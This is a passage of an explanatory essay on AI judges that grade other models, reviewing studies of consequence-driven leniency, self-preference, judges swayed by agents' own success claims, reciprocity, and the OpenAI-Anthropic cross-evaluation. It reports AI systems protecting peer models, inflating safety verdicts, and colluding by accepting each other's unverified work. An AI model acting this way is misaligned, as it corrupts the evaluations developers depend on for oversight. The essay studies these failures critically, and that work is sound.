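The incentives would be different if a developer paid raters according to how an AI judge scored their ratings and then trained the next judge on those ratings. Raters would earn more by agreeing with the judge, and training would reinforce any leniency it already had.

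## AI models that grade other models

Developers often have an AI judge label a new model's answers as safe or unsafe, because people can't read thousands of them. The new model usually doesn't rate the judge in return, so the judge has no reason to inflate its scores to avoid retaliation or repay a favour. But it might still be lenient if it is told what a low score would lead to. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by telling three AI judges about the consequences of their verdicts.

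### Telling judges what their verdicts will do

The researchers prepared 1,520 answers before judging began. The prompts came from HarmBench and WildGuard, two safety tests, and from MT-Bench, which asks ordinary questions. Good answers, subtly harmful or misleading answers, refusals and blatantly harmful answers each made up a quarter of the set. Each judge labelled every answer under four sets of instructions, producing 18,240 judgements in total.

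| Instructions | What the judge learned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing about consequences |
| Retraining | Models with consistently low scores will have to be retrained |
| Decommissioning | Models with consistently low safety scores will be removed permanently |
| Deployment | Models with consistently high safety scores will go out to millions of users |

The largest shift on the two safety tests came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. It labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers unsafe under the baseline instructions, but only 23.3% under the deployment instructions. On average, the share of answers labelled unsafe fell by much less, between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points depending on the judge and the condition.

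Because the answers never changed, differences between them can't explain the shifts. The baseline was one short sentence telling the judge that it was a helpful assistant, while the other three versions added a notice that began "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision. A judge might react to any such notice, which weakens the baseline as a control. A better baseline would announce the same audit without saying what happens afterwards.

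The results also varied more than the averages suggest. The two safety tests produced 72 comparisons with the baseline, one for each combination of judge, test, type of answer and condition.

| | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

Leniency was clear on HarmBench. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 was consistently more lenient, while the other two judges were stricter more often than they were lenient. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of the 72 comparisons showed no increase in strictness (their detailed results add up to 56) and calculate that chance would produce this less than one time in a thousand. But the calculation counts "no change" as leniency and treats the comparisons as independent. The three conditions share a baseline, so a judge that happened to be strict in the baseline run would look lenient in all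 three.

DeepSeek-V3 labelled 73.8% of the flawed MT-Bench answers unsafe at baseline and 61.3% under the deployment instructions. Yet all three judges tended to become stricter about refusals, which are unhelpful but harmless.

A more lenient judge can be more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly labelled 10% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe at baseline and 7.3% in each of the other conditions. The shift is more worrying for blatantly harmful answers, of which it detected 96% at baseline but 92% under two of the three notices.

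A keyword search of 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences in the reasoning model's written thinking. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. However, the search may not have worked properly, because it found no matches even for everyday words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

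### Why a promise of deployment might make a judge lenient

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, since a mistake could then affect millions of people. They call the judges' greater leniency a paradox and suggest that models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high.

A simpler possibility is that the judges favoured the model they were rating. A low score could get that model retrained or removed, and a high one would get it deployed more widely. A judge that scored to benefit the model would be lenient in all three conditions. Such leniency would resemble the labour-site employers' reluctance to harm workers.

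Under this explanation, permanent removal should have produced more leniency than retraining because it sounds much worse, but the average shift was 2.6 points for removal and 3.0 for each of the other two. The judges may also have scored leniently because the instructions suggested that their writer wanted the model to pass.

Reversing the consequences would help distinguish between these explanations. The notice could say that models with *low* scores will be deployed and models with high scores retired, perhaps because the developer wants weak models for training exercises. A judge that favours the rated model should then become stricter, while one that becomes lenient whenever a notice mentions high stakes should still be lenient.

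All three judges were open-weight models more than a year old when the study appeared. Gupta and colleagues didn't test the leading proprietary models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Newer models may be partial to one another, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight of them, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes tried to protect another model without being told to, especially one that had been cooperative.

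### Twelve models that scored each other

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models from nine companies rate one another in January 2026. Each model wrote 35 questions, and all 12 answered all 420. Every model then scored every answer from 1 to 10, including its own. The models did this three times:

- with the answers in random order and the names visible
- with the answers in a fixed order and the names hidden
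- with the answers in random order and the names hidden.

The ranking used the last version and left out models' scores for themselves.

Most models scored their own answers higher than the other models did, which suggests self-preference, though several showed almost no gap or a negative one. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because it includes the judge's general leniency. Suppose a model gives its own answers 9.0 and the others give them 8.3. If that model scores every model's answers 0.6 points higher than other judges do, only 0.1 of the 0.7-point gap is self-preference. Hiding names doesn't necessarily prevent self-preference, since a model may recognise its own style or score that style higher without recognising it.

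Showing names helped some models and hurt others. The order of the answers also seemed to matter, because the model fixed in first position scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order. But the same model always held that position, so the model itself may have contributed to the difference.

Some judges were much more generous than others. Models that received higher scores from their peers tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.685). This could be partly because the calculation leaves out self-ratings, so the average score the best model gives doesn't include the best model's own answers. If the models' true averages ranged from 7 to 9, the best model would give an average score about 0.18 points lower than the worst model would, even if both were equally strict. Adjusting for judges' leniency left the top five in the same order and moved no model by more than two places.

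Margalit and colleagues also had the models score answers to two sets of questions with known answers: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model's average score from its peers correlated closely with its accuracy, at 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, models' scores for themselves had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.54.

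These correlations compare the averages of 12 models, and judging a single answer is harder. For 540 answers to the models' own questions, the correlation between peer models' scores and a human's was 0.52. The human scorer was one of the researchers, so this is a rough check. None of these figures can rule out inflation that all the judges share.

Above all, the experiment didn't test reciprocity. No judge was shown the scores it had received from the others, so none could base its own scores on them. Margalit and colleagues point out that a model could improve its rank by giving competitors lower scores, but the instructions didn't encourage this.

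### Checking the published scores for pair effects

Margalit and colleagues released the raw scores, which would allow a better test for mutual generosity than the published analysis. Every model rated every other model, as the social relations model requires. Only 257 of the 420 questions have a complete set of scores, so an analyst could start with those:

1. Average the scores from the version with random order and hidden names. This gives 132 figures, one for each model's view of each of the 11 others.
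2. Subtract each judge's leniency and each model's general standing.
3. Check whether what remains in the two directions correlates across the 66 pairs.
4. Repeat this with the scores from the version where names were visible.

If the correlation appears even when names are hidden, a likely cause is similar taste. Two models with similar training might each prefer the way the other writes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had two models in the group, and these three pairs are worth examining separately. If the correlation appears only when names are visible, some models probably favour each other by name. Splitting the questions into two random halves would show how much of each result was noise.

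Even a strong correlation couldn't be due to reciprocity, since the judges weren't shown the scores they had received. It would still be a useful baseline for a second experiment in which they were shown those scores.

### Judges that miss failures

A judge can also be lenient because it fails to detect what went wrong. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on recordings of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each of the 1,019 recordings as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges normally received the last five screenshots and the agent's own text about its reasoning and actions at each step.

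The judges wrongly accepted failed runs about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. Failures made up 57% of the recordings, so a judge equally likely to get either kind wrong would make the first error about 1.3 times as often as the second. Leniency varied a lot between judges, as the results for five of them show. The last column covers a harder subset, mostly recordings that the human annotators disagreed about.

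| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 79.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

Sun and colleagues trace the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. When they removed the agent's text, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots changed only 5–7%, no more than running the same judge twice on the same recording. If an agent reports that it has saved a file, the judge may accept this even though the last screenshot shows an error. Judges were also worse at catching mistakes visible only on the screen than mistakes in planning, which show up in the text.

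Accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the agent's account, so ignoring it isn't a solution. Some of the judges may also tend to answer yes in general, but that alone wouldn't explain why they detected some kinds of failure much more easily than others.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI code reviewers that rewarded clear names and helpful comments but missed defects in how the code would run. One judge's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. An automated attempt to improve its instructions accidentally deleted the scoring guide, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's many 4s and 5s. Most of the reference scores came from another model that Wahi's team had calibrated against engineers' scores, so they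 aren't a fully independent standard.

Hiding names or scores would not help a judge that has missed a failure, but better evidence or training might. Sun and colleagues trained an open model on about 100,000 examples of judgements, including many failures. The model accepted 85.0% of successful runs and caught 86.2% of failed ones, so it was accurate and had almost no bias toward accepting or rejecting runs.

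### Returning favours and harm in repeated games

Researchers have used games to test whether models can reciprocate. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds at a time. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

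The opponents were simple programs. Some were generous and kept cooperation going, while others tried to exploit anyone who cooperated. A player that returns favours and harm should cooperate more with the generous programs, and less right after an opponent betrays it.

| Difference in how often the model cooperated | Three reasoning models | Two instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| With generous opponents, compared with exploitative ones | +29 points | −3 points |
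| After mutual cooperation, compared with after a betrayal | +49 points | −7 points |

The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more often with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, but Olmo-3-7B-Think only 2 points more. Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model, which is trained to follow instructions but doesn't reason at length first, cooperated more after a betrayal. When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total, its gap between generous and exploitative opponents grew to 80 points.

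Models can also react to how others have treated third parties. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, built a system in which agents decide whether to help a stranger at a loss to themselves, and the stranger then comments publicly on the decision. In the basic game no two agents meet again, so nobody can repay anyone directly. Agents used the comments to identify those who refused to help, and gradually stopped helping them.

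These results show that some models can reciprocate when the rules reward it. They are weaker evidence about ratings, because a player in the prisoner's dilemma loses points by cooperating with someone who defects, while an AI judge normally loses nothing by scoring honestly. A judge also has no reason to retaliate if it doesn't remember being rated. Both conditions could change if a developer ranked models by each other's scores, told them so, and let them keep a record of who had scored them badly. Publishing judges' names might matter too, since Jung and colleagues found that reasoning models in single-round games cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when told that future opponents would see their choice.

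### Showing a judge the score it received

A direct test of reciprocity would give an AI judge a high or low score at random, tell it which model gave the score, and then have it rate that model. No published experiment seems to do this with AI judges. In the closest experiments, two agents repeatedly check each other's work.

In one game, paired AI agents each complete a task and then accept or reject their partner's work. They may accept it only if they receive a full record of how it was done, but the record is too long to send, so they should reject everything. Over several rounds, however, many pairs start accepting each other's work.

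*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the feedback the agents receive rather than to an exchange of favours. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the quality of the work. Because the partner's work was correct about 87% of the time, an agent that followed the rule was usually told that it had been wrong to reject. Accepting was therefore the better guess, whether or not the partner was accepting too. When the researchers trained a model to base its verdicts on evidence, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65% to 1%.

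In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that an agent often kept accepting a new partner's work even though the partner rejected the agent's work, which reciprocity can't easily explain. Neither study randomised how favourable a verdict an agent received, so neither can show how much reciprocity contributed.

A proper experiment would also have to deal with anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models also read that an earlier attempt at the task had received a low score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its average by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1 by 0.41. In a test with one model, a warning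 to ignore the earlier score didn't reduce the effect.

A judge that has just read "you received 3 out of 10" might therefore give the next answer a low score without any thought of revenge. To separate the two, an experiment could vary who gave the score. Suppose model A has to rate an answer by model B, and the scores come out like this:

| What A reads before rating B | A's average score for B |
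|---|---|
| B gave A's work a 9 | 7.5 |
| B gave A's work a 3 | 6.0 |
| C gave A's work a 9 | 7.2 |
| C gave A's work a 3 | 6.6 |

A scores B 1.5 points lower after being shown a 3 from B instead of a 9. When the score came from C, the drop is 0.6 points, so that much of the effect is anchoring or something like it. The other 0.9 points depend on B having given the score.

Those 0.9 points could reflect retaliation, or a returned favour after the 9. They could also reflect an inference about ability, if A concludes that a model that misjudged good work probably writes poor answers. Telling A that B's score was assigned at random should remove that inference, but it would also remove much of the reason to retaliate. A better test might be to make A's work plainly good or plainly bad and see whether a fair 3 has the same effect as an unfair one.

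### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their findings on 27 August 2025.

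The companies published their reports on the same day, so the public saw both at once, as Airbnb's users do with reviews. But the reveal was simultaneous only if neither company had seen the other's findings while it could still change its own, and the shared publication date doesn't show that. Each company also knew from the start that the other was writing about it, so either could have been lenient in the hope of lenient treatment.

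Each company's report criticised the other's models, so the two did not simply praise each other. But the exercise can't show whether each softened its criticism because the other was evaluating it too. It involved only one pair of companies, which used different tests on different models, and there was no matching report from an evaluator with no models of its own under review. Any bias could also have made the criticism harsher, since the two compete for customers and each gains if the other's models look unsafe.

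To measure inflation, an outside group could run both companies' tests on the same models and write up the results without seeing the published reports. If a third company, such as Google, joined, each company could also grade one that doesn't grade it back, as can be done in peer grading.
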